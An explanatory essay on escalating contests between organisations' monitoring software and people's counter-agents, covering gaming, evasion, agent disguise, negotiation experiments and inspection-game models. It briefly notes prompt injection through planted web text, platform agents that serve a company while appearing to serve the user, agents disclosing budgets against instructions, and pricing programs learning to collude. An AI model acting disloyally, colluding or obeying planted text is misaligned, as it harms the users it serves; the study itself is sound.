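# What happens when people and organisations deploy agents against each other's agents

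## Principals, monitoring agents and counter-agents

Organisations use software to decide whom to trust, admit, pay or refuse. A bank scores each card payment for signs of theft, a website sorts human visitors from automated ones, an employer ranks applications before a recruiter reads any, and an insurer checks claims against its rules. The people and firms these decisions affect increasingly respond with their own software, which they use to hide, to give the organisation's software information that scores well, or to draft objections. Each side then changes its software in response to the other's changes. Sociologists, lawyers, economists and computer scientists have all studied parts of this, mostly separately and with different terms for the same things.

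### Who acts for whom

An agent is software that acts with some independence on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Both terms are older than computing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes agency law as covering the relationships among a principal, an agent and third parties. Under that law, the agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means that the benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal.

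In current AI research, "agent" usually means something narrower. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 prominent products, each of which had to be able to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the world outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, call such a system a language model agent when calls to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) play a crucial part in it. An ad blocker that compares each web request with a list of known advertising addresses and blocks the matches would fail most of the Index's tests. It still counts as an agent in the broad sense, because it acts for its user against somebody else's software without asking each time, and the other side has to respond to it.

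A monitoring agent observes, scores, filters or manages other parties for its principal. A counter-agent is an agent that a monitored or targeted party deploys in response. The labels depend on a party's position in a contest, not its size or virtue. For example, a large company is the monitored party when a review site's software computes its rating, and it may well post fake reviews to raise that rating.

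### Ways of answering a monitor

The owner of a monitor usually can't directly observe what they want to know. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that in advance, so the lender's software uses information that has correlated with repayment in the past. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) calls the hidden quality the "key characteristic" and the observable substitutes "proxies".

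Gaming a monitor means changing what it measures without changing what it is meant to measure. Suppose a health insurer scores customers using data from their fitness trackers. Strapping the tracker to a dog is gaming, because it raises the customer's score without improving their health. Taking up running improves both, so it is not gaming. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) draws the same distinction in machine-learning terms, between people who alter their recorded features while their true category stays the same and people whose true category changes too. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. An applicant who removes drunken photographs before a recruiter's software finds them may be hiding poor judgement or showing the good judgement the recruiter wants.

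Evasion means avoiding detection or measurement. A driver who takes back streets on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints is evading them, whether drunk or sober. Bambauer and Zarsky treat evasion as a form of gaming, but it seems better to keep the two apart, because evasion leaves a monitor with missing data, while gaming leaves it with data that look sound but are not.

Contestation is an open challenge to a monitor's decision, for example an appeal. The sociologist Gary Marx (2009), in *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe*, lists it among twelve ways people resist surveillance. The subject may reframe an unfavourable result, bring in rival experts or claim a right. Van den Boom argues in *The right to game AI-systems* that gaming is itself a legitimate act of contestation in insurance, health and welfare. This argument has some merit where no appeal exists. Unlike an appeal,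 though, gaming works best when the monitor's owner doesn't notice it, so the owner may never learn that something is wrong.

Marx's list also includes counter-surveillance, or watching the watcher, as when a worker records a supervisor's harassing remarks. Software can do this too. Kapoor and colleagues want people to have agents that monitor the matching services of online platforms for predatory behaviour.

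### One round, step by step

A round begins when an organisation deploys a monitor. The monitor often works well at first, because its makers fitted it to the behaviour of people who were not yet reacting to it.

The targets then learn what the monitoring agent reacts to. They read published rules, compare refusals, or send test cases and see which get through. Those with most at stake tend to learn fastest. American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on highways once told officers to look for a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a large drug ring knows more about where drivers run into trouble than an innocent traveller does. A round can also end here if the targets can't act on what they learn. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms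 only in a narrow range of situations, even when the owner discloses a good deal. Some proxies, such as a person's education or past employment, are hard to change.

When the targets of monitoring can respond, somebody builds a counter-agent and shares it. Sharing the tool matters more than the original discovery, because the people who install it don't need to understand the monitor. Some of these tools work only if many people use them. AdNauseam is a browser extension that clicks on advertisements in the background to spoil the profiles that advertisers build. *POTs* (2018), in its survey of technologies that people affected by a system can use against it, notes that AdNauseam has no observable effect without a critical mass of users.

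As the tool spreads, the monitor's error rate rises, and its owner tightens or rebuilds it. The owner can collect more data, add proxies, change the model often, keep its workings secret, rely on facts that people can't easily change, or get a law passed against the counter-agent. In security work, this is the cycle of detecting, evading and retraining. Tightening is the easiest response, but it can block more legitimate users. In an invented example, a website receives 10,000 visitors, of whom 100 are bots. Its monitor catches 90 of the bots and wrongly blocks 1 in 100 of the human visitors, or 99 people. After the bots' software is updated, the monitor catches only 45. The owner lowers the threshold for suspicion until the monitor catches 90 again, but it now blocks more human visitors too. If it blocks 5 in 100, the site turns away 495 people to stop the same number of bots as before.

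Honest parties and honest software therefore meet new friction. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 10,000 of the most popular websites with software that was identical except for the name it gave. When it called itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page on a person's behalf, 21% of sites refused it and another 5% served an altered page. When it called itself Firefox, like an ordinary browser, 0.5% refused. The sites had some reason to refuse ChatGPT-User, since the requests did not come from OpenAI's published addresses and could have been an impostor's. The researchers also had Anthropic's genuine fetcher request pages that had been refused to their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. So a good deal of the friction falls on agents that declare what they are but cannot prove it, and the person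 waiting for the answer doesn't see it. Developers could avoid nearly all of this friction by having their agents claim to be browsers, which gives them a perverse incentive to disguise the agents.

Each side then adapts to the other's countermeasures, a pattern Marx traces through the history of the lie detector. Subjects stepped on a tack hidden in a shoe to distort their readings, so examiners had them take their shoes off. When subjects clenched muscles, examiners put sensors in the chair. The leading manual on beating the test now recommends biting the tongue. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes a similar pattern in search, where both sides use software. For decades, it reports, tools have adapted rapidly to each change in how search engines rank pages, reverse-engineering the change and pushing their customers' pages back up.

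Co-adaptation is repeated change of this sort, with each side responding to the other's last change. It becomes escalation if the effort, cost or severity of the measures rises from round to round. It reaches a settlement if neither side would gain from another countermeasure.

### How this differs from two programs playing a game

Programs also adapt to opponents in ordinary games. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Tomei, 2025) uses the board game Go as its model. In 2016 the program AlphaGo found a surprising new move, and Lee Sedol, its human opponent, adapted to its style and won a game. Researchers later used AI to find a trick with which amateurs could beat top programs. But the comparison is limited, because both players in a Go game know they are competing and accept the same rules, and a defeat doesn't harm anyone else.

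Principals who deploy monitors and counter-agents may not know what those agents are doing. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this problem using the economists' term "information asymmetry", meaning that the agent has access to information its principal lacks. Better tools could narrow the gap, though *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) predicts that it will persist because monitoring is costly. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents in their index gave users no way to step in once a task had begun. Users also may not know whose interests their agent serves. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish agent advocates, which serve only the user, from platform agents, which a platform company controls and which follow its business interests while appearing to work for the user. A shopper using a platform agent could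 therefore have it working against them in a contest they don't know about.

Even perfectly loyal agents will clash if their principals' interests diverge, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They also stress that software is easy to copy. One counter-agent can serve millions of people, and a flaw in it then exposes all of them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that over 700 million weekly users have access to ChatGPT's shopping features. Human shoppers make mistakes in different directions, but copies of one agent share the same biases, so a seller can find and exploit those biases by trial and error without knowing how the agent works.

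People outside the contest may also end up paying. The usual worry is that if some customers use assistants to avoid hidden fees, sellers will make up the loss by raising the headline price, and customers without assistants will pay more. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car-rental market in which language models played renters, assistants and sellers. Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers' terms were fixed, and $8.70 once sellers could adapt. A simpler model, calibrated to the behaviour of the same language models, had predicted that renters without an assistant would pay $3.60 a day more. In the simulation they paid $0.40 more, with a margin of error that includes zero.

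That is mildly reassuring, but the simulated renters read the small print on more than 80% of days, while field studies find that at most 1% of real shoppers do. Whether bystanders end up worse off probably has to be determined separately for each market.

### Lawful and unlawful counter-agents

A thief who uses software to make stolen cards look like normal spending has no legitimate interest to weigh against the bank's. That leaves the practical questions of how much the thief gets away with and how many honest customers the bank inconveniences. But a courier who wants to know how an app sets the pay, a patient seeking a treatment that a doctor has ordered, and a shopper who doesn't want advertisers to follow every click each have a legitimate interest. So does the firm on the other side, which has a service to run, a policy to apply or a website to pay for.

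Disguising a browser hides a card thief as well as a shopper, so the technique alone does not distinguish these cases. For this reason, Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as a neutral word, and they find motives behind it "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". They say American law helps people game credit decisions by requiring lenders to explain them, but punishes false reporting in tax. They also suspect that judgments of gaming depend on status, so that the same strategy is considered cheating when poor people use it and shrewd when rich people do.

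Monitors deserve the same scrutiny. A website may block agents to keep out thieves, or to protect its advertising revenue, since agents do not look at advertisements. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) predict in *Superplatforms Have to Attack AI Agents* that the largest platforms will sabotage users' agents for the second reason, though they do not recommend this. Judging all evasion alike would lump theft together with self-defence and assume that whatever people are evading deserved their cooperation.

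### What language model agents change

Most of the contests above are older than language models. The first thing the models change is how easily people can adapt. In cybersecurity, *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes earlier automation as expensive and closely tied to specialist expertise. In other areas, adapting was simply tedious. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes controlling floods of AI-written submissions by scoring features that a program can count, notes that people have always been able to rewrite a document to fit a limit, but the work used to slow them down. Now people routinely ask a chatbot to cut a text to fifteen pages while keeping its scope. The paper proposes scoring several features at once, so that reducing one increases another. It acknowledges that this only delays the point at which every countable feature is useless and someone has to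 judge the content.

Language model agents can also use interfaces made for people. Platforms have long been able to control other companies' software by charging for their official programming interfaces or closing them. Lin and colleagues explain that this does little against an agent that reads the screen, clicks and scrolls like a customer, and that such an agent is much harder to detect. Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of the 30 products they studied presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic, while 7 published stable names and addresses that websites could use to check them. Amazon has threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity over an agent that did not identify itself. Reading web pages also makes agents vulnerable, because they can mistake text planted there for instructions.

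Agents also increase the volume of appeals, complaints and applications. People limit how many they submit because each one takes an evening. An agent removes that limit, so a monitor designed for a few submissions has to handle many, even if every one is honest. The monitor's owner can buy the same models, so easier adaptation does not by itself favour either side.

### Six contests

Six contests are good tests of where deploying agents against each other leads. Ad blocking has run for many years between lawful users and lawful publishers, so if such contests have a natural end, it should be visible there. In fraud detection, banks cannot bargain with the criminals, so the only question is whether a monitor can keep up. Gig workers depend for their income on the platform software that manages them, and their tools show what a counter-agent can do for the weaker party. In health insurance,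 both sides can automate the same paperwork, with patients in between. In job applications, the information itself may lose value, because employers learn less about an applicant from a letter that took no effort to write. Personal agents on websites are the newest case and the one in which language models matter most, and the two sides still disagree about whether an agent must say what it is.

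## Four views of where escalation leads

People who write about these contests hold four views of how they will end, and few hold only one. On the correction view, counter-agents will correct an imbalance, because companies and institutions have had software working for them for years and the public has not. On the waste view, the contests will lead to a lot of wasted effort and occasional instability. On the settlement view, most contests stop once technology, a bargain or the law leaves neither side a useful next move. On the resource view, the side with more money and better agents wins.

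### The correction view

On the correction view, customers who use agents are responding to software that companies were already using against them. Airlines often use software that adjusts fares to get as much as possible out of travellers, and social networks use software that picks posts to keep people scrolling. Boulos (2025) gives both examples in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* and argues that a loyal agent could push back by filtering the feed as its user prefers or by comparing flights across times and airlines.

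Kapoor and colleagues make the most detailed case. They distinguish intermediaries by whether they represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does; by whether they serve the people they connect or themselves; and by whether they only pass things along or decide what the two parties can do. They argue that today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and set the terms of the relationship. eBay, for example, detects and prohibits users' attempts to exchange contact details, which keeps buyers and sellers from dealing directly.

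Language model agents would then strengthen whoever controls them. An agent that handles someone's shopping, messages and reading collects far more information about that person than any single website does. The person also checks less for themselves, and would find it hard to switch to a new agent without years of information about them. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform companies to control most of the early successful agents, because they already have the users and the data and need a return on the billions they have put into AI models. If that is right, people will get agents in any case, and the open question is whether those agents will serve their users or the platform companies.

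One proposal is for agent advocates, which serve only their users. An advocate could block tracking, or read a platform's pages and pass on the content without the advertising. It could also combine feeds from several social networks, which would make it easier to leave one of them. Publishers needn't lose from this, because an advocate could read an article, decide whether it was worth the price, and provably forget it if not.

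Consumer groups make a similar argument. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that work for you from agents that work on you, and calls for agents with a strong "duty of loyalty". It describes a personal advocate for everyone that would also look for patterns across many customers and organise collective action. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) applies the idea to decisions by institutions. Most proposals for making institutions answerable for their AI rely on transparency, oversight and guardrails. The article argues that these are incomplete because people still have no standard way to query an institution's AI on their own terms. Trusted personal agents would question and contest the AI's decisions for them.

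All of this fails if platforms can block the agents. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas therefore propose a legal right to deploy an agent on any platform that a person may use. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) lists their four conditions: the agent must work through the user's own browser and credentials, act only at the user's direction, identify itself as an agent acting for a specific user, and collect no more data than the transaction needs. Their main argument is that people may already hire a personal shopper, so they should be able to use software for the same task.

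American law currently leans the other way. PPC Land's *Why your AI agent can't book flights yet* reports that Fradkin and Imas trace the problem to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a federal appeals court ruled that continuing to access a site after its owner has explicitly forbidden it counts as unauthorised access. Platforms can therefore ban outside agents and offer their own. Fradkin and Imas call the platform's version a "bowling-shoe" agent, since the venue supplies it, and the user's version a "bring-your-own" agent. Boulos wants a broader right of access, covering people's data as well as the systems they depend on. (Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.)

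Rinehart thinks the strongest objection is that the government would have to override private contracts and force platforms to accept agents. Companies would then need to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled the standards. Rinehart's more practical objection is that one person's agent can run many copies in parallel, while a human shopper is slow, and shopping sites did not plan for customers like that. This objection seems strong against unlimited access, but it is weaker if requests are capped, because a cap would hold an agent to something like a human pace.

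Loyalty is a harder problem. In ordinary agency law one agent owes loyalty to one principal, but *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape how an AI agent behaves. An advocate could therefore have divided loyalties without anybody intending it. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has solved this problem, that a company selling advocates might later turn them into platform agents, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They claim only that agent advocates would be better than the platform agents people will otherwise get, which is easier to defend than a claim that advocates would make markets fair.

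### The waste view

According to the waste view, each move in a contest can make sense for the person making it, while the moves together leave almost everyone worse off. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses job applications as an example. An applicant whose agent writes a tailored letter for every vacancy gains an advantage, but when most applicants do this, employers receive several times as many applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Websites face a similar problem. They don't charge for each page request, partly because a single request costs so little, and that arrangement becomes harder to sustain when agents send far more of them.

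Haggling may also go on for longer. People stop negotiating when they have better things to do, but an agent's main cost is computing, which keeps getting cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and keep going. A landlord who received hundreds of such approaches would need an agent to answer them.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to save people a great deal of searching and to weaken firms that profit from customers' mistakes. They would manage congestion by putting a price on it. Social networks could charge for each post, for instance, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge automated visitors for each page. Fradkin, one of the paper's authors, also supports the right to deploy agents, which is consistent with the paper's position.

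*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how negotiating agents could waste the gains from trade. Economists have long known that a principal can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than the principal is. In practice, people can only find human negotiators who are so stubborn, but they can, at least in theory, make software as stubborn as they like.

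Suppose a seller would accept as little as $50 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. A sale at any price in between creates $50 of benefit for the two to divide. The seller programs an agent to refuse anything below $85, hoping to keep at least $35 of that benefit. The buyer programs an agent to refuse anything above $65. No price satisfies both agents, so the sale falls through and the $50 is lost, although both people would have accepted a price of $75.

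Hadfield and Koh call this a possible "race to the bottom" but don't claim to show that it happens. In the bicycle example, either person would do better to give way once they knew the other would not. So the loss depends on both people fixing their agents' instructions in advance, or on each waiting for the other to give way.

Agents may also have a way out of escalation that human negotiators don't. If they can read each other's source code, they can base their behaviour on it, for example by cooperating only with a program that will cooperate in return. Hadfield and Koh cite a proof that this can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. This seems unlikely to help in most contests between monitors and counter-agents, because a bank that published its fraud detector's code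 would be helping thieves. Cooperation between agents can also hurt everybody else. In simulations, separate pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

Hammond and colleagues also worry that the system may never stabilise if every agent keeps changing its strategy in response to the others. It can enter a feedback loop, in which each agent reacts to the previous one's output. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Later research concluded that high-speed trading programs didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances.

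A system can also cycle without settling. Even in auctions whose rules make honest bidding each bidder's best strategy, automated bidders that keep adjusting to one another can fail to settle on honest bids. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the outcome. Researchers have found chaos in many simple models of learning agents, and in some of these it becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among frontier AI systems.

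Trading programs can do damage before a person has time to react, whereas an insurance appeal or a job application takes days or weeks. The flash crash is therefore a better guide to automated pricing and bidding than to most contests between institutions and the public. The argument about waste doesn't depend on instability, since a job market in which everyone sends ten times as many applications could be stable and still waste a great deal of effort.

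### The settlement view

People who expect contests to settle usually argue from a particular market. Their arguments rely on four mechanisms: technical limits, saturation, bargains and law.

Escalation reaches a technical limit when one side runs out of moves. Researchers on ad blocking, for example, have argued that publishers and blockers have only a limited set of moves. Cofone and Strandburg point out that people can't easily change many of the facts a monitor uses, which suggests a similar limit, since a target that can't respond can't escalate.

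Saturation is the point at which improving an agent further no longer helps its user. The first job applicants to use letter-writing agents stand out, but that advantage disappears once the others have agents too. After that, a slightly better letter may make no difference that an employer would notice. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if the returns to agent quality diminish sharply, agents will become something like web search, free to use and perhaps funded by advertisers. That would end the race for better agents, but an agent funded by advertising would hardly be the kind of advocate Kapoor and colleagues have in mind.

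Shops and AI companies are already trying to strike bargains. Shops have a motive to do so, because one that shuts out every agent also shuts out customers who want to buy. Rinehart reports that eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me" agents outright, but that most retailers haven't done the same. The e-commerce company Shopify requires a human to review the purchase and steers developers towards its own checkout. Google developed a common protocol for agents and merchants with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Rinehart would let such experiments continue without governments choosing among them.

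The law can settle a contest in favour of either side. A right to deploy agents would stop platforms from banning them, while a firm rule that platforms may exclude anyone they like would make it risky to build agents that ignore a ban. Either rule would remove much of the uncertainty that both sides now try to exploit, though it would not stop people willing to break the law.

Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that such contests do not converge, and that "every solution reshapes the problem". The argument draws on research in computer security. A standard classifier, such as a program that sorts payments into honest and fraudulent, assumes that the behaviour it measures is independent of the classifier. When people adapt to beat it, that assumption is false from the day of deployment. The defender also has to protect every point, while an attacker needs only one weak spot and can move to another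 after each repair. Retraining on attacks already seen doesn't prevent new ones.

This is a serious objection, but Li's examples are spam, fraud and computer intrusion. In these, one side is usually breaking the law or hiding, so there is nobody to bargain with and a court order achieves little. Bargains and laws have a better chance between a website and its customers. So Li may be right about criminals, and the settlement view may be right about lawful parties.

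Li's treatment of spam also shows that a contest can go on forever without doing much harm. The paper opens with spam filtering as a task that AI handles reliably and where each error matters little. Later it gives spam on a hobbyist forum as an example of endless adaptation, with spammers getting round every detection method within weeks. The two accounts are compatible because most people's email remains usable even though the contest is never settled.

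### The resource view

The resource view is about who wins, whether or not the contest ends. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to mean differences in power and outcomes that arise because people differ in their access to agents, or in the quality or number of agents they have.

Availability comes first, because a person without an agent can't compete. An agent has to be on sale, legal and technically usable where the person lives, and the person has to be able to afford it and work with it in a language they know. Quality covers the agent's ability to reason, its speed and reliability, its temperament, and the outside tools and databases it can reach. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent with no access to other systems can give advice but can't act. Quantity matters because someone with many agents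 can try many approaches at once.

A side with weaker agents can partly make up for it by using more of them. Several ordinary agents sometimes outperform one excellent agent, especially if they use different models or have different jobs. Copies of the same agent help less, because they tend to produce the same answers.

Sharp and colleagues give two reasons for treating inequality in agents differently from earlier inequality in technology. Using many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. Agents also compete directly with one another. Your neighbour's faster computer doesn't make yours work any worse, but your result in a negotiation gets worse if the other company has a better agent.

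They do not say that the richer side must win. Agents could fill in forms and pursue benefits for people who can't afford a lawyer, and falling prices could make a good-enough agent available to almost everyone. They discuss a "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a useful agent, even if others had better ones. The stronger claim that the side with more resources will generally win needs evidence that an inferior agent leaves its user substantially worse off.

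### Experiments with unequal agents

The main experiment Sharp and colleagues cite is by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses, and had language models haggle over a random 50 of them. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds. Each of the nine models played both roles.

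To measure the cost of having the weaker agent, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones, and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing. Buyers with a weak agent paid about 1% to 2% more than buyers with a strong one, and sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' percentage loss of profit would be larger than the drop in price, because they still have to cover the wholesale cost. The figures are averages in dollars over a set that includes houses, so the most expensive items dominate them.

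Weak agents also made plain mistakes. The smaller of the two Qwen models exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the most careful model. Some buyers' agents told the seller how much they had to spend, despite being told not to, and then paid more than the retail price. One result counts against the resource view. Agents with large budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom.

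Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude, its AI model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded on an internal message board without consulting its owner. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one run's deals were carried out. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods in person.

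People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price in the market was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale.

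Participants mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but a moderate preference for Opus can't be ruled out either. If people can't tell that their agent is costing them money, they have no reason to switch, so shopping around won't fix the problem.

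In both experiments the better agent got the better price, but the results differ on which side loses more by using a weak agent. Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's, while Anthropic found effects of about 12% to 13% of the mean price on both sides. One possible reason is that the products Zhu and colleagues used had a known retail price, which gives a weak buyer a reference point that a second-hand bicycle lacks.

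Neither experiment tested escalation. The agents' principals couldn't switch to a better model after a bad deal, and nobody adapted their strategy to the other side between rounds. So the results show how much worse people do with an inferior agent at one point in time, and that gap might shrink if the weaker party can later buy the same model. The models are also old now, and Anthropic's participants were colleagues with little reason to exploit each other. A company negotiating with strangers could well use its advantage more aggressively.

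### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement arises because the views answer different questions. A contest can settle and still be wasteful, for example if every applicant has to use an agent to keep up. It can also settle on the stronger side's terms, as it would if platforms won a clear legal right to ban outside agents. Supporters of the correction view fear that outcome.

The correction and resource views also share a starting point. Kapoor and colleagues want public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, because they think agent advocates will otherwise be too weak or too dependent on the companies they are supposed to resist. They also respond to the waste view's concerns by proposing clearinghouses to check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, and by suggesting that users might tell their agents to deal only with equally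 capable agents. The second proposal could limit an arms race, but it's not obvious why the side with the stronger agent would agree to it.

### Five points of disagreement

Some disagreements remain after all this, and evidence from actual contests can help with each of them.

1. Whether adaptation settles. Li expects no end to it, and Hammond and colleagues show how it could cycle or become unpredictable. The settlement view needs cases in which both sides could still act and chose to stop. A pause while one side prepares its next move doesn't count.

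2. Whether a monitor can keep up. Attackers can look for the weakest spot, but the monitor's owner may see far more of the activity than any one attacker does. A bank also doesn't have to catch every thief. It has to keep its losses to a level it can afford without turning away too many honest customers.

3. Who ends up ahead. The correction and resource views partly use different yardsticks here. A courier with an agent may earn more than a courier without one, and still fall further behind a platform that has improved its own software in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues would count the first comparison as a success, while Sharp and colleagues would also want to know about the second.

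4. Who pays. Shahidi and colleagues expect costs to fall on people who merely share a market with agents, such as employers with too many applications to read. In Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market, however, customers without assistants paid hardly any more when others had them. The answer may depend on whether anyone can pass the costs on, as an insurer can through its premiums.

5. Whether rules can hold. Fradkin and Imas's right of access depends on agents saying what they are. As the test by Chen and colleagues showed, websites currently give developers a reason to disguise them. A rule that requires honesty will be hard to enforce for as long as that is true.

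## Whether mutual adaptation settles down in theory

Mutual adaptation settling down is close to what game theory calls an equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each party, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. But parties who adapt step by step may never reach an equilibrium, and if they do, they can all be worse off than before the contest began.

### Buying an agent

Suppose two rival companies each decide whether to buy an agent. An agent costs 3. It takes 5 from a rival without one and nothing from a rival with one. The table gives company A's result first and company B's second.

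| | B does not buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| A does not buy | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| A buys | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

A does better by buying an agent, whatever B does. Buying earns A 2 instead of 0 if B has no agent, and limits A's loss to 3 instead of 5 if B has one. The same is true for B, so the contest settles at once with both buying. This outcome has the lowest combined total in the table and leaves each 3 worse off than if neither had bought.

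This is a prisoner's dilemma, a problem that predates software. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how the political scientist Robert Jervis applied it to arms races. In his account, each state has a reason to arm whatever the others do, all would be better off if they held back, and nobody can enforce an agreement. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) finds the same structure among young researchers competing for academic careers. A professor who uses AI to raise a research assistant's visible output makes every competing assistant look worse, so the others have to follow.

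The dilemma exists at any price between 0 and 5. If the agent cost 1, both companies would still buy it, but each would lose 1 instead of 3. Cheaper agents therefore increase the incentive to buy but reduce each company's loss when both do, at least if the companies don't spend the savings on better agents.

Hadfield and Koh worry about stubborn bargaining agents, which pose a different problem because a side does better by giving way to an opponent that won't budge. Here, a side never gains by holding back, so a promise of restraint can't be relied on unless someone can enforce it. States have no court above them that can do so reliably, but companies and their customers usually do.

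### Evasion and inspection

When one side tries to evade the other, each side's best choice depends on what the other is doing. Researchers have studied this since the 1960s using inspection games, which they first used to plan checks on arms treaties.

In an invented example, a website admits bots that declare themselves and keep to a slow pace. A bot's operator can evade the limit by disguising the bot as a human visitor. The operator gains g = 20 by evading but loses p = 80 if caught, because the site closes the account. The site loses c = 1 each time it checks a visitor closely. Catching an evader prevents harm of d = 10, and a check catches an evader with probability s.

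If the site never checks visitors, every operator evades. The site then gains by checking everyone, and if the checks are reliable, operators no longer gain by evading. But when nobody evades, the checks waste money and the site drops them. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the site checks some visitors at random and some operators evade.

If the site checks a share q of visitors, it catches an evader with probability qs. Evading therefore earns g(1 − qs) − pqs on average, while obeying the limit earns 0, so the two are equal when q = g/(s(g + p)). If a share x of visitors are evaders, a check brings in xsd on average and costs c, so it breaks even when x = c/(sd). At these two rates, neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

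| Chance that a check catches an evader (s) | Visitors checked | Visitors evading |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |

Suppose the operators get a counter-agent with a better disguise, which cuts s from 1 to 0.5. Both rates double. Honest visitors face twice as many checks, and the site's average loss per visitor rises from 1 to 2. The evaders gain nothing in the end, because the extra checks cancel out the better disguise. The site also catches twice as many evaders, 4% of all visitors instead of 2%, so a rise in catches does not mean that a monitor is working better.

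Below s = 0.2 the formula gives an inspection rate above 100%, which means that even checking everyone deters no one, and every operator evades. At s = 0.15, for instance, an operator who is checked every time still gains 5 on average by evading. The site keeps checking everyone until s falls below 0.1, when the catches are no longer worth the checks, and then it stops. So a monitor can weaken gradually for a long time and then fail suddenly. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give general formulas of the same form, in which inspection also deters only if an inspected violator can expect to lose more in fines than they gain.

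The evasion rate c/(sd) doesn't depend on g or p. If the site doubled the penalty to 160, operators would evade as often as before, and the site would only cut its checks from 20% to about 11% of visitors. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) examines this paradox with a model in which citizens and inspectors learn by comparing themselves with others and copying those who are doing better, instead of calculating what to do.

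Criminals and inspectors who adapt in this way never reach the equilibrium. When inspections are rare, crime spreads, which makes inspection worthwhile. Crime then falls, inspectors lose interest, and crime returns. In very large populations this cycle repeats forever, and the average crime rate over a full cycle equals the equilibrium rate. Higher penalties don't change that average, but they can make the swings much wider.

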